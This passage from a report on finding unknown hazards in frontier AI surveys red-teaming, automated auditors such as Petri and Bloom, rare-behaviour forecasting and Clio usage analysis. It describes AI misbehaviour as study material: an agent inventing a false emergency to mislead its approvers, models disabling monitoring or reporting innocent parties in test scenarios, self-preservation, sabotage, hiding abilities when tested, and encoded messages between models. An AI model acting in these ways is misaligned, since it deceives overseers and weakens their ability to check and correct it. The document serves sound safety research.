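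### Do numbers mean anything without a precedent?

Mylius argues that qualitative expert judgement may be the most suitable method for the severe risks of frontier AI, because data are sparse and numerical methods can fail for events that have never happened. The SaferAI team partly agrees. If amateurs have never attacked a certain kind of industrial site, the number of attackers without AI is zero. Experts can't express AI's effect as a multiple of that number, because any multiple of zero is zero, so they have to estimate the new number directly, without past attacks to guide them. Murray and colleagues say that modellers would need a different approach for entirely new kinds of attack.

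An unprecedented event can consist of steps that have happened before. The Reactor Safety Study estimated the probability of a catastrophic failure without a record of past disasters by examining pumps, valves and human errors separately. However, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out that this approach assumes engineers can specify most of the ways a system could fail, an assumption that, as with HAZOP, suits a reactor better than a general-purpose AI system.

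Experts can also use the absence of an event to estimate its risk. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on their frequency. If such attacks happened once a decade on average, there would be only about a 5 per cent chance of going thirty years without one. But this limit applies to a world without today's AI models, so the experts can start from it but still have to judge how much AI has changed the risk.

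Murray and colleagues' main argument for numerical estimates is that they can be proved wrong. If a developer predicts that AI will "significantly" increase damage, almost any outcome fits. If it predicts a tenfold increase and damage stays the same, it has a reason to review its model. Checking predictions against outcomes works well for common crimes such as ransomware, but much less well for rare disasters. Ten years without a disaster would be consistent with both a forecast of a 1 per cent chance per year and a forecast of 0.1 per cent.

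Numbers also let a developer compare a risk with a limit. Campos and colleagues give the example of a limit of 10 per cent per year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), which examines five industries including nuclear power and submarine operations, argues that AI companies should base decisions on risk models of this kind, as those industries do. Aviation regulators, for instance, allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. They can check such a figure against a long record of flights, but AI developers have no similar record.

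The EU Code asks developers to use "state of the art" methods for risk modelling without defining them, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports no consensus on what those methods are. Wisakanto and colleagues offer a compromise in which assessors choose from bands that span orders of magnitude. This avoids false precision, but the bands still leave out any pathway that nobody has identified.

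Estimates made without a precedent are therefore more useful for comparing pathways that a team has already drawn than for showing that the total risk is low. The experts' reasons can also help the team find new pathways. If one expert thinks 2 attempts in 100 would succeed and another thinks 40 would, averaging them to 21 hides why they disagree. The second expert may be assuming that attackers have help from an employee. If the diagram shows only outsiders, the team can add a pathway that includes an employee.

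## Open-ended red-teaming

In *red-teaming*, people use the model itself and try to draw out harmful behaviour. They may see something that nobody had imagined, whereas experts on a panel can describe only what they imagine a model might do. The term covers two kinds of work, only one of which identifies hazards.

In a *stress test*, testers start from a harm on the developer's list and try to get past the safeguards against it. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from DALL-E, an image generator. Testers found a type of request that got past its defences against sexually explicit images, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before release without changing its list of hazards.

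In an *exploratory exercise*, testers look for hazards that aren't on the list. People testing GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations, noticed that it occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked to.

An exploratory exercise can't be scored like a stress test, by the share of attempts that succeed, because nobody knows how many hazards there are to find. Its testers also don't have to attack anything. OpenAI's use of "red-teaming" includes looking for harm that can follow from ordinary requests, new abilities and circumstances outside the system. The bank run described earlier would fall under this wider meaning, since every customer makes a reasonable request.

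Testing called "open-ended" does not always search for new hazards. In the work that OpenAI describes as "open-ended testing", each outside laboratory uses its own methods to assess a particular capability. The open-ended testing that the EU Code requires also takes place while the developer analyses a risk it has already identified. A reviewer can usually tell whether an exercise was meant to find new hazards or assess known ones by reading the testers' instructions.

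### Designing an exploratory exercise

Stelling and colleagues turned the standard that Campos and colleagues set for red-teaming into criteria for judging a framework. Under these criteria, the developer should commit to a pre-release process dedicated to finding unknown risks. It should describe the testers' resources, time and access and explain why these are adequate. It should say what expertise the testers need to recognise a hazard and why it believes the team has it. The same criteria apply to red-teaming by staff and by outsiders, but the process run by staff carries 70 per cent of the weight.

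The criteria set no minimum number of testers or hours, so much depends on how developers explain their choices. A reviewer can assess a reason such as "Our agent runs unattended for weeks, so testers will have it for two months", but not a bare claim such as "We gave testers sufficient time".

The developer of the update agent from earlier sections, which installs software for 40,000 businesses, first has to choose the testers. Ahmad and colleagues recommend varying their profession, education, age, location and language. For the update agent, the team might include a security engineer, a hospital IT manager and a shopkeeper with no technical staff. *Reality Check* (2025), a paper on evaluating AI's real-world effects, argues that members of the public can reveal unusual uses and cultural or linguistic failures that experts wouldn't anticipate. At OpenAI, staff usually choose the first areas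 to test because they have seen the early results, and outsiders then refine or widen the choice.

The developer then decides which version of the model the testers will use. Each has drawbacks, which Ahmad and colleagues set out:

| Version | What testers can learn | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Early model without safeguards | What the model can do before the developer restricts it | Abilities that appear only after further training |
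| Later model with some safeguards | New abilities, and whether the model refuses harmful requests | How the finished product behaves |
| Near-final model with most safeguards | How the model and the protections around it work together | How the developer detects and responds to misuse after release |
| Released product | How everything works in normal use | The chance to find a hazard before users do |

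An exploratory team needs at least two versions of the model. It can find hazards in an early version while there is still time to change the model, and it can use a near-final version connected to the product's real tools to find hazards that depend on those tools. Ahmad and colleagues note that an ordinary chat window encourages more exploration than a form that leads testers through set tasks. Direct access through an API lets testers run many requests automatically, which they would need to study a large group of agents.

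Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* and found time limits ranging from thirty minutes to two weeks. Short exercises are likely to miss rare behaviour. If the update agent does something dangerous in one job out of 1,000, a tester who gives it 200 jobs has an 18 per cent chance of seeing it. Twenty such testers would have a 98 per cent chance between them. After release, if every business gave the agent one job a day, the dangerous behaviour would occur about forty times a day.

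### What to ask for instead of a list of harms

OpenAI often gives testers who look for new risks open-ended instructions and freedom to explore. With complete freedom, people who don't know where to begin will probably begin with harms they have read about. A developer can instead give them situations to work in. For example, it might ask a shopkeeper to use an agent in their own business for a month and write down anything it does that they didn't expect, even if it seems harmless. The shopkeeper would then say who would be affected if the agent did the same for every customer.

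Ahmad and colleagues suggest pairing each area of testing with a starting question about what the risk is, who it would harm and who or what would cause it. One of their areas is tool use, such as making purchases and financial transactions.

A developer can spread testers more evenly by generating their instructions from a template. *STAR* (2024) filled a template with different combinations of details, such as the race and gender of the people a tester should try to make the model insult. It covered hate speech and stereotypes, which are listed harms, but a developer could fill the same kind of template with users, tasks and tools. One tester would then get "a school, during exams, with permission to restart computers", and another "a payroll office, on the last day of the month, with permission to delete files".

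Testers also need a form for recording what they find. According to Ahmad and colleagues, this form usually has space for the conversation, the category of harm, a severity rating and the reasons for the rating. For exploratory work, it should also record which version and tools the tester used, what they were trying to do and what they expected to happen. The list of categories needs a "none of these" option, because without one testers will force an unfamiliar finding into a familiar category and nobody will notice that it was new.

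### From a finding to a new hazard

Imagine that the shopkeeper's assistant hasn't yet approved an update. The agent sends him a message saying that criminals are attacking the shop's software at that moment, although it has no evidence of this. He approves the update, which is genuine and works well. The shopkeeper reports the message because it surprised her. The developer could handle her report in five steps:

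1. **Repeat it.** Staff recreate the situation many times and vary the details, to learn how often the agent invents an emergency and when.
2. **Compare it with the list.** They look for an entry with the same source, route and harm. The list includes malicious updates, but nothing about an agent misleading the people who approve its work.
3. **Write a scenario.** Thousands of employees receive false alarms and learn to approve updates without reading them. An attacker then publishes a malicious update, and nobody stops it.
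4. **Classify it.** If the list has a broad entry for malicious updates, this is a new route to a known hazard. The developer may still want a separate entry, because an agent that misleads its supervisors could weaken many other safeguards.
5. **Update the threat models.** Staff revise every threat model that counts on human approval to prevent harm.

The last step, acting on what red-teaming finds, is easy to neglect. Under Stelling and colleagues' criteria, either a new type of risk or a new route to a known one counts as a discovery. Either should lead to further risk modelling, and one finding may affect several threat models or all of them. A developer could therefore meet the standard for exploratory work by finding only new routes to known risks, without ever adding a hazard to its list.

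### What testers have found

Early exercises mostly produced new examples of known harms. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic hired 324 people in the United States, mainly through an online marketplace for small tasks. The instructions asked them to "make the AI behave badly" and offered a few example topics, but let them decide what counted as harm. After each message, testers saw two replies and chose the more harmful one. At the end, they rated the attack from 0 to 4.

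The testers made 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes, with four kinds of safety treatment. Models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types showed no such trend. The harmful replies ranged from insults to subtler unethical advice. Ganguli and colleagues' introduction had listed many such harms from earlier research, and the harms they found were similar to those from a previous automated study. The exercise was open-ended, but it wasn't designed mainly for discovery. Nearly half of the attacks went to a single model because Anthropic needed the results as training data.

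OpenAI relied more on specialists. In August 2022 it began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4, which it released the following March. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI guessed which areas carried the most risk, tested them, adjusted its plans and repeated the process. OpenAI cautioned in the report that this was "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks".

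Ahmad and colleagues report a result that came closer to discovery: testers found that GPT-4 could turn text into simple codes and back again. OpenAI worked out afterwards why this ability might matter, and studied whether one model could encrypt a message that another could read. People already knew that computer programs could exchange coded messages, so this was a new source of a familiar concern. In a later open-ended exercise on DALL-E 3, testers found gaps in OpenAI's protections against misleading, sexual and self-harm images, all of which were known harms.

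Campos and colleagues recommend OpenAI's red-teaming of GPT-4o as a good foundation for a systematic search. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, who spoke 45 languages between them and worked in four phases from early March to late June 2024. In the first phase, ten people tested an unfinished version that could reply only once per conversation. In the second, thirty had longer conversations with a version that had early safeguards. Sixty-five took part in each of the last two phases. In the fourth, they used the near-final model through its phone app and could talk to it in real time. OpenAI asked the testers to explore the model's abilities, look for new risks and test the safeguards, so the exercise combined both kinds of red-teaming.

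The imitated voices were the clearest surprise. OpenAI already knew from its work on an earlier voice system that criminals could use artificial voices to impersonate people. The testers found that a model could also imitate someone by accident, which is a new route to a known hazard by this report's definitions. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to use approved voices and added a program that ends the conversation if the voice changes. In internal tests, this program caught every meaningful change.

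During early testing, some people spoke to GPT-4o as if they had formed a bond with it. One said, "This is our last day together." Researchers had already written about attachment to AI, but OpenAI concluded that it needed to study emotional reliance over longer periods and with a more varied group of users.

The red-teaming of GPT-4o, the best-documented exploratory exercise, led OpenAI to change the product but not the hazards it tracks. OpenAI scored the model in the same four categories as before, and its 2025 framework doesn't track either of the two findings, accidental voice imitation and emotional reliance. This may have been reasonable, because OpenAI reserves those categories for severe harm.

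None of these four exercises clearly found a hazard that nobody had already named. This evidence is limited, because developers choose which findings to publish and may have kept a more surprising one private. The models were also much weaker than current ones. GPT-4o failed all 100 attempts at tasks meant to show whether it could copy itself and acquire resources. Testers of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face in July have far more behaviour to explore.

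### How instructions and teams change the results

Feffer and colleagues tested the effect of red-teaming instructions. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises, including Anthropic's, and rewrote each for three types of harm: physical, psychological and harm to people's autonomy. They named each harm at three levels of detail, from a broad heading to one specific example, which gave 45 versions. An AI model used each version to write 100 attacks, which the researchers tried on five other models or copies, for a total of 22,500 attempts. Another AI model judged 20,812 usable replies.

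Overall, the broadest instructions succeeded in 18.3 per cent of attempts, the middle level in 16.1 per cent and the most specific in 17.3 per cent. More detail led to fewer successes for physical harm and harm to autonomy, but the most detailed instructions worked best for psychological harm. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a severe physical harm leads a well-protected model to refuse, and that a narrow target can also limit the attacker's search.

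Attempts succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time when the instructions included examples, compared with 14.4 per cent when they didn't. They succeeded less often when the instructions defined harm (15.1 per cent) than when they didn't (18.7 per cent). These two results are less certain because the researchers didn't add or remove the examples and definitions themselves, and the original instructions also differed in other ways.

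The choice of harm affected the odds of success almost as much as the choice of model. A typical change in the type of harm altered the odds by a factor of 1.24, and a typical change of model by 1.31. These changes would raise a success rate of 17 per cent to about 20 and 21 per cent, respectively. If an exercise finds little harm of a certain type, its instructions may therefore be the reason.

The experiment used AI attackers, and people might respond differently to examples. It also counted successful attacks rather than distinct hazards, so an attacker that copies one example 500 times may succeed often without discovering anything. Examples could therefore improve a stress test but spoil an exploratory exercise. Feffer and colleagues didn't test this, but a developer could by giving examples to half of its testers and counting how many distinct hazards each half reports.

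There is less evidence about who should take part. At Anthropic, about 50 people made roughly 80 per cent of the attacks, more than 600 each, while everyone else made fewer than 30 each. The results therefore mostly reflect what those 50 people thought of trying. Among the 115 testers who answered a survey, nobody was under 25 and only two were 65 or older, so they could easily have missed a hazard that mainly affects teenagers. Ganguli and colleagues couldn't check how testers' backgrounds affected the attacks because they had collected the data anonymously.

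Experts who tested DALL-E 2 raised copyright and trademark problems, but Anthropic's testers didn't. The difference may come from the experts' knowledge, but DALL-E 2 also produces images, which raise different copyright questions from text.

### Why exploratory exercises miss hazards

Paying testers by the amount they complete can lead them to repeat what worked before instead of looking for unfamiliar harms. Anthropic paid most of its testers for each set of five conversations, and they could finish at least two sets an hour, spending about six minutes or less on each conversation. Anthropic asked for a single topic in each conversation and a short plan beforehand, which encourages some variety. Paying by the hour, with a bonus for findings unlike any already in the log, would encourage more. Anthropic also let testers avoid subjects that upset them. This protects testers, but it means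 fewer people test the most disturbing subjects unless the developer recruits and supports specialists for them.

Some behaviour takes longer to appear than a test session lasts. Most red-teaming conversations at Anthropic lasted between one and four exchanges, but emotional reliance may take months to develop, and an agent may begin to cut corners only after weeks of routine work. As well as running short sessions with many people, a developer can have a few people use the product for a long time.

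Other hazards appear only when many agents interact. To find a bank run, for example, a team has to put many agents with different owners in a simulated market, release bad news, and watch the bank as well as the agents.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Testers often use new accounts, invented companies and strange sequences of requests, which differ from ordinary work. Stelling and colleagues warn that advanced models might conceal dangerous abilities. Testers can make a test harder to recognise by doing real work in the actual product, but they can't be sure that the model took the exercise for normal use. If testers see nothing worrying, the developer should record how realistic the exercise was.

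Testers may see a hazard and not recognise it. Ahmad and colleagues expect this problem to grow, because people need more knowledge to judge a more capable model's answers. A tester with no training in chemistry can't tell whether a chemical procedure would work. A chemist might spot that danger immediately but overlook a financial one.

Finally, a finding may never reach the people who maintain the threat models. After an exercise, OpenAI sorts the examples by whether an existing policy covers them. If none does, staff decide whether to write a new policy or change how the model should behave. This works well for correcting behaviour. In the shopkeeper's case, staff might decide that the message broke a rule about honesty, train the agent not to raise false alarms, and then close the report without asking what else depends on human approval.

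Secrecy can also keep red-teaming findings out of threat models. Ahmad and colleagues advise strict control over findings that could help attackers, and the people who write threat models may not be allowed to see them. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined commits the developer to using red-teaming findings in its risk models. A developer could require the relevant threat model's owner to sign off each finding before it is closed, and to record what changed or why nothing did. It would have to name someone in advance to do this for findings that fit no existing threat model.

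## Automated probing and usage data

Red-teamers have time for a limited number of conversations before a release, and they mostly test what they have already thought of. A developer can widen the search by having AI models do some of the probing, or by studying what happens when millions of people use a model. Both methods produce far more material than anyone can read, so developers rely on software to summarize it. What they learn depends on what the software is designed to detect and who reads the summaries.

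### One model sets tasks for another

*Automated capability discovery* is a capability-first search in which an AI model chooses the tasks. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, call the model that sets the tasks the *scientist* and the model under test the *subject*. One model can play both roles. The search repeats these steps:

1. The scientist reads a random selection of tasks from an archive, which starts with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting.
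2. It writes a new kind of task as a short program, with examples, instructions for the subject and a way to score the answers. It also checks how easily the subject solves the task and adjusts the difficulty.
3. It compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it unless it is "interestingly new".
4. The subject attempts the task several times. A program checks answers that are simply right or wrong, and an AI judge scores the rest.
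5. The task enters the archive, as a capability if the subject consistently succeeds or as a failure if it consistently fails.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at about 10 cents each. Software sorted the tasks by similarity into 25 clusters, including code generation, puzzles and legal interpretation. About a fifth of the scientist's proposals were still new at the end, so the search hadn't run out of new tasks.

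Lu and colleagues asked people to check the results. The participants judged 92.2 per cent of the tasks clear and valid, and their verdicts on GPT-4o's answers largely matched the automated judge's. The *F1 score*, which falls when the judge passes wrong answers or rejects right ones, was 0.86 out of 1. The judge was slightly too lenient, and its verdicts matched people's least on very difficult tasks, where a dangerous new ability is likely to show up first.

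Surprisingly, GPT-4o solved a seventeen-clue logic riddle that Lu and colleagues couldn't find online, but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row. When the scientist told it to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat", it did the first two but didn't replace "dog".

None of these findings identifies a hazard by itself, because the scores show whether the subject succeeded, not what somebody could do with the skill. For example, testers noticed that GPT-4 had some skill with simple codes. The archive would list that as a success in cryptography, and a person would still have to work out why it might matter. The tasks were also single text exchanges, which can't show how an agent behaves over weeks of work.

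The choice of scientist model made a large difference to the tasks. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 set them for GPT-4o, it produced 2,873 new tasks in 46 clusters. Many were stranger, such as designing a language for creatures that communicate by echo. Repeated runs with the same scientist produced similar collections of tasks, so a developer will probably learn more by adding a second scientist than by running the first one again.

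### Automated auditors

Other tools examine a model's propensities. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduces a free tool in which an *auditor* model holds conversations with the model under test. A researcher writes a *seed instruction*, which describes a situation and usually the behaviour to look for. The auditor then plays the user and invents the documents and tools that the model under test sees. It can also return to an earlier point and try a different approach. A judge model scores each conversation, and the researcher reads the most worrying ones.

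In one seed, the auditor plays a hospital administrator who asks the model to review a patient's case. The files include a setting that turns off monitoring and a memo saying that the hospital will shut down AI systems that favour expensive treatments. The auditor checks whether the model disables the monitoring before it recommends an expensive treatment.

Petri's first release came with 111 seeds and 36 scoring dimensions. Anthropic says that Petri relies on people for its hypotheses because current models are poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch. Several dimensions name a specific behaviour, such as deceiving the user or self-preservation, but the judge also scores "misaligned behavior", a deliberate catch-all, and "needs attention". A team looking for new hazards could start with conversations that score high on these two dimensions and low on every specific behaviour.

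When Anthropic ran the seeds on fourteen models, some tried to report apparent wrongdoing by the fictional organisations they worked for. Anthropic already knew of this hazard, having studied it in a joint exercise with OpenAI. But researchers who read the conversations identified four possible influences on this behaviour and tested them. In one test, models sometimes reported a company for dumping clean water into the ocean, although the water was safe according to the documents. This showed how an agent could harm people who had done nothing wrong.

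Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, including some on secret cooperation between agents. It recommends that seed writers draw on real incidents, safety research and conversations with colleagues. A team compiling a list of hazards by hand would use much the same sources, so an automated audit can have the same gaps.

Bloom, a companion tool, needs an even more definite starting point. As Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bloom*, the researcher names a behaviour, and the software works out what to look for, invents scenarios, runs them and scores the results. Gupta and colleagues measured four behaviours in sixteen models:

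- encouraging a user's delusions
- sabotaging a long task when instructed to
- self-preservation
- favouring itself when it has to choose between options

Gupta and colleagues recommend Petri for exploring and Bloom for measuring how often a known behaviour occurs. On forty conversations, the best judge model's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with human ratings. They also instructed models to show one of ten odd habits, and Bloom could tell these models from ordinary ones for nine of the habits. The exception was self-promotion, because the test revealed that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the instructed one.

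Models may behave better when they recognise a test, so much recent work has tried to make tests more realistic. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how hard it was to tell Petri's conversations from real use. Audits that looked for cheating on coding tasks scored 4.6 per cent on average, rising to 32.8 per cent when the auditor had real system prompts, tools and code. Greater realism can also hide what a test is meant to show, as when Anthropic made opportunities to misbehave less obvious and some models missed them.

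Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, when it released the third version. Mitchell (2026) reported the transfer on 8 May in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* adds audits inside real coding agents. Its *Petri Bloom* writes seed scenarios from a general description of a behaviour, which users still have to provide.

*ANCHOR* (2026) starts from real cases of harm and has the auditor play a malicious user who wants an agent to cause that harm. This method suits stress tests of known hazards. *AuditBench* (2026) comes closer to testing discovery. It trained models to have secret behaviours, then gave an investigator model a set of tools and asked it to work out what each behaviour was. The investigator sometimes failed to make good use of accurate clues from a tool. The test was still limited to behaviours that people had thought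 of in advance.

| Method | What people supply | What the software supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Automated capability discovery | A few trivial tasks | New tasks, answers and scores for success |
| Petri | A situation and usually a behaviour | Conversations and scores |
| Bloom and Petri Bloom | A behaviour | Scenarios, conversations and scores |
| *ANCHOR* | Real cases of misuse | A malicious user and attempts to cause the harm |
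| *AuditBench* | Models with planted behaviours | Guesses at what the behaviours are |

### What a clean test result means

Automated tests are cheap enough to run in large numbers, but rare behaviour can still escape them. If a behaviour occurs with probability *p* in each query, the chance that *n* random tests all miss it is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a behaviour occurs once in a million queries, 10,000 tests have a 99 per cent chance of missing it. If people then send the model 100 million queries a day, the behaviour will appear about 100 times a day.

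The same formula shows how much a developer can conclude from finding no cases. Setting it equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives an upper 95 per cent confidence bound of approximately 3/*n*. A developer that finds no cases in 10,000 tests therefore cannot rule out a rate as high as about 3 in 10,000. The last column below applies this upper bound to 100 million queries a day.

| Tests without a single case | Highest rate still plausible | Cases per day at that rate |
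|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 3,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 |

These limits hold only if the tests are a random sample of real use and the judge detects every case. If the judge misses half of them, the limits double. People write Petri's seeds to provoke bad behaviour, so the seeds aren't a random sample. The share of bad conversations therefore doesn't show how often such behaviour will occur after release.

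### Forecasting rare behaviour

A developer can get more information from each test by measuring how close the model came to misbehaving. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this with the *elicitation probability*, the chance that a given query produces the behaviour. When asked 10,000 times for instructions for making chlorine gas, a model might comply once. A single test would probably record a refusal, but the elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000.

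Jones and colleagues estimate this probability for each test query and look at how the highest values grow as they add queries. Suppose that the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁴ and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. In the pattern they found, it shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 10,000 queries would then have an exponent of 2.25, or a probability of about 1 in 180, and the worst of 100,000 would have an exponent of about 1.69, or a probability of roughly 1 in 50. In practice, they fit the trend to the ten highest values in the test set and extend the line.

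To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 queries about each of nineteen dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, including those with smaller test sets, 72 per cent were. The method underestimated the true value in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method. It also produced useful forecasts for multiple-choice questions about seeking power and avoiding shutdown.

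The forecasts assume that people will send the same kinds of query after release as the developer used in testing. Attackers may send different kinds, since they adapt to each model. Jones and colleagues also checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test set, whereas a popular model may receive billions of queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) instead estimates how likely one particular query is to produce a harmful answer. The method steers the model towards harmful answers so that they occur often enough to count, then corrects the estimate for the steering.

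Both methods require the researcher to define the harmful behaviour first. They can show that a known hazard is more common than tests suggest, but can't reveal a hazard that nobody has described.

### Finding patterns in real use

Once people are using a model, their conversations may show behaviour and uses that nobody thought to test. Reading the conversations would invade users' privacy, and there are too many to read anyway. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic uses AI models to summarise them:

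1. A model notes basic facts about each conversation, such as the language and the task, and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups conversations whose descriptions have similar meanings.
3. A model writes a title and summary for each group, again without private details.
4. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, and another model removes any summary that still contains private information.
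5. Clio arranges the groups from broad to narrow, and staff explore them on a map. They can colour the groups by features such as size or growth.

Analysing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49. Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on almost 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew, and it assigned 94 per cent to the right category. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final summaries. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) has since questioned how well Clio protects users, by studying ways to extract private information from its output.

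In a sample of a million conversations, web and mobile app development was the largest category, at more than 10 per cent. Staff also found people using the model to interpret dreams and run role-playing games. Japanese and Chinese conversations were more likely than others to be about caring for elderly people. A team could use these topics to find situations for its testers, although the topics aren't hazards themselves. If many people ask about caring for an elderly parent, for example, the team could invite carers to test the model's advice.

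### What misuse investigations reveal

For safety work, Anthropic turns off some of these privacy protections. It keeps small groups of conversations and can trace them to individual accounts, although only a few authorised members of staff may see the results. Tamkin and colleagues report three cases in which this led Anthropic to remove accounts:

- Many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they formed a spam operation.
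- Many accounts used the same complicated prompt to produce sexual role-play.
- Several accounts were reselling access to Claude without permission.

The main advantage of usage data for identifying hazards is that it can reveal some harms that appear only across many harmless-looking requests. A tester who examined one conversation at a time would have missed the spam operation, for example. When developers publish such cases, other companies can search their own data for the same pattern and add it to their lists of candidate hazards. But a misuse report covers only what the company caught and was willing to publish.

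Anthropic also used Clio when it expected surprises. In October 2024 it released a model that could operate a computer and examined a large sample of the resulting conversations, because it knew its red-teaming couldn't anticipate everything. Staff used the results to refine safeguards and act against some accounts. Before that year's US elections, they looked for unknown harms in political conversations. Most of the activity they removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules already prohibited.

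Clio also revealed errors in Anthropic's automatic filters, which often missed translations of sexually explicit text and flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures as harmful. All these findings helped Anthropic enforce its rules or improve its safeguards, but none added a new kind of severe harm to the hazards its framework tracks.

### Replaying conversations before release

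Usage data normally arrive too late to influence a model's release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, published on 16 June 2026, describes a way to use them earlier, in which OpenAI takes real conversations with older models and has an unreleased model write new replies. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI first looks for new kinds of misbehaviour and then estimates how often each kind will occur after release. The conversations contain few signs of a test because they began as real ones. The Decoder reports that in trials with GPT-5 models the method correctly predicted error trends 92 per cent of the time.

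Such findings can be quite specific. GPT-5.1 Thinking, for example, had learned to use a search tool as though it were a calculator, a habit that OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". It would be hard to derive this from a general list of harms. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, include it and emotional reliance among nineteen categories that they measured across five models. They don't say whether staff first noticed it in usage data. OpenAI now checks other models for it, but it isn't a tracked category in the company's framework.

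Sheahan and Carroll tested whether outsiders without access to private conversations could use the same method. They took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and had each model write a new final reply. Then they compared the rate of each behaviour in these replies with the rate in OpenAI's private data. The two rates differed by a factor of 3.6 on average, and 95 per cent of the predictions were within a factor of about eleven. That is accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones. But for the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so it is of little use for studying agentic work, where new hazards seem most likely.

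In another test, Sheahan and Carroll gave a judge model each of fifteen models' replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked it to describe anything misaligned, without the list of categories. They used the answers to rank the models, but a developer could also group the descriptions by similarity and look for any that match no entry on its list of hazards. By the arithmetic above, a behaviour could occur in 3 of every 10,000 replies and still not appear in a sample of 10,000.

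### What usage data leave out

Replaying old conversations can't show what people will do with an ability that older models lacked. For example, people didn't ask models to operate a computer before models could do it. A developer that adds such an ability still has to watch the first weeks of real use, and by the time it finds a hazard, the hazard may already have caused harm.

Developers can never see some uses of their models. When a company releases an *open-weight* model, people can download it and run it on their own machines, and the company receives no record of what they do. Some business customers have *zero-retention* agreements, under which the developer doesn't keep their conversations. Clio excludes these accounts even from safety investigations. If the hospitals that use the update agent from earlier sections had such agreements, its developer could see the agent's mistakes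 in shops but not in hospitals.

Privacy rules also limit what staff can learn from the conversations they do have. *CLIOPATRA* gives fifty conversations as an example of a minimum group size. In a sample of a million, that would hide any pattern found in fewer than one in 20,000 conversations. Lowering the minimum, as Anthropic does for safety work, helps only partly. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. It also can't show what users intended or what they did afterwards.

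Finally, somebody has to recognise that a pattern is dangerous. Before the bank run described earlier, Clio might show a large group titled "Move savings to a safer bank". An analyst looking for fraud would have no reason to open it, but a bank supervisor might ask how many of those customers used the same bank and whether their agents all read the same news. If the privacy protections work, the titles contain no personal details, so a developer could show them to outside experts on banks, hospitals or schools.

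## Foresight and intelligence-analysis techniques

Test results and usage data describe models that already exist. To prepare for later models, or for unexpected uses of current ones, a developer can borrow techniques from military planners and intelligence analysts, who have long tried to foresee how rivals might use technology.

### Technological surprise

The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), a report for the US Army, describes surprise as a mismatch between what people expect and what they experience. It divides technological surprise into four types:

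- a breakthrough in science or engineering, such as American stealth aircraft that could avoid Soviet radar
- secret progress, such as Britain's success in reading messages from the German Enigma machine
- faster progress than expected
- a new use for existing technology, as when Germany grouped its tanks into fast-moving divisions in 1940 and broke through the French line

Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, give the Soviet atomic bomb as an example of unexpected speed. The Soviet Union tested it in 1949, at least five years earlier than American intelligence had expected.

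They also review why surprises happen. Sometimes nobody collects the right information or passes it to the people who need it. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, legal and cultural barriers kept intelligence agencies and law enforcement from sharing what they knew in time. In other cases people have the information but don't believe it. American analysts saw signs of a Communist build-up in Vietnam in 1968, but didn't expect a major offensive during the Tet holiday. People can also find a new use for a familiar technology, as when soldiers in Ukraine dropped grenades from small drones designed for hobby photography. The bank run described earlier would be a surprise of this kind.

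The Defense Science Board advises the US Secretary of Defense. Its 2009 report, *Capability Surprise*, lists eighteen cases of surprise, including Pearl Harbor and the roadside bombs of the Iraq war. The board concluded that somebody had foreseen nearly every one. Officials usually had hundreds of plausible warnings and no method for deciding which to act on.

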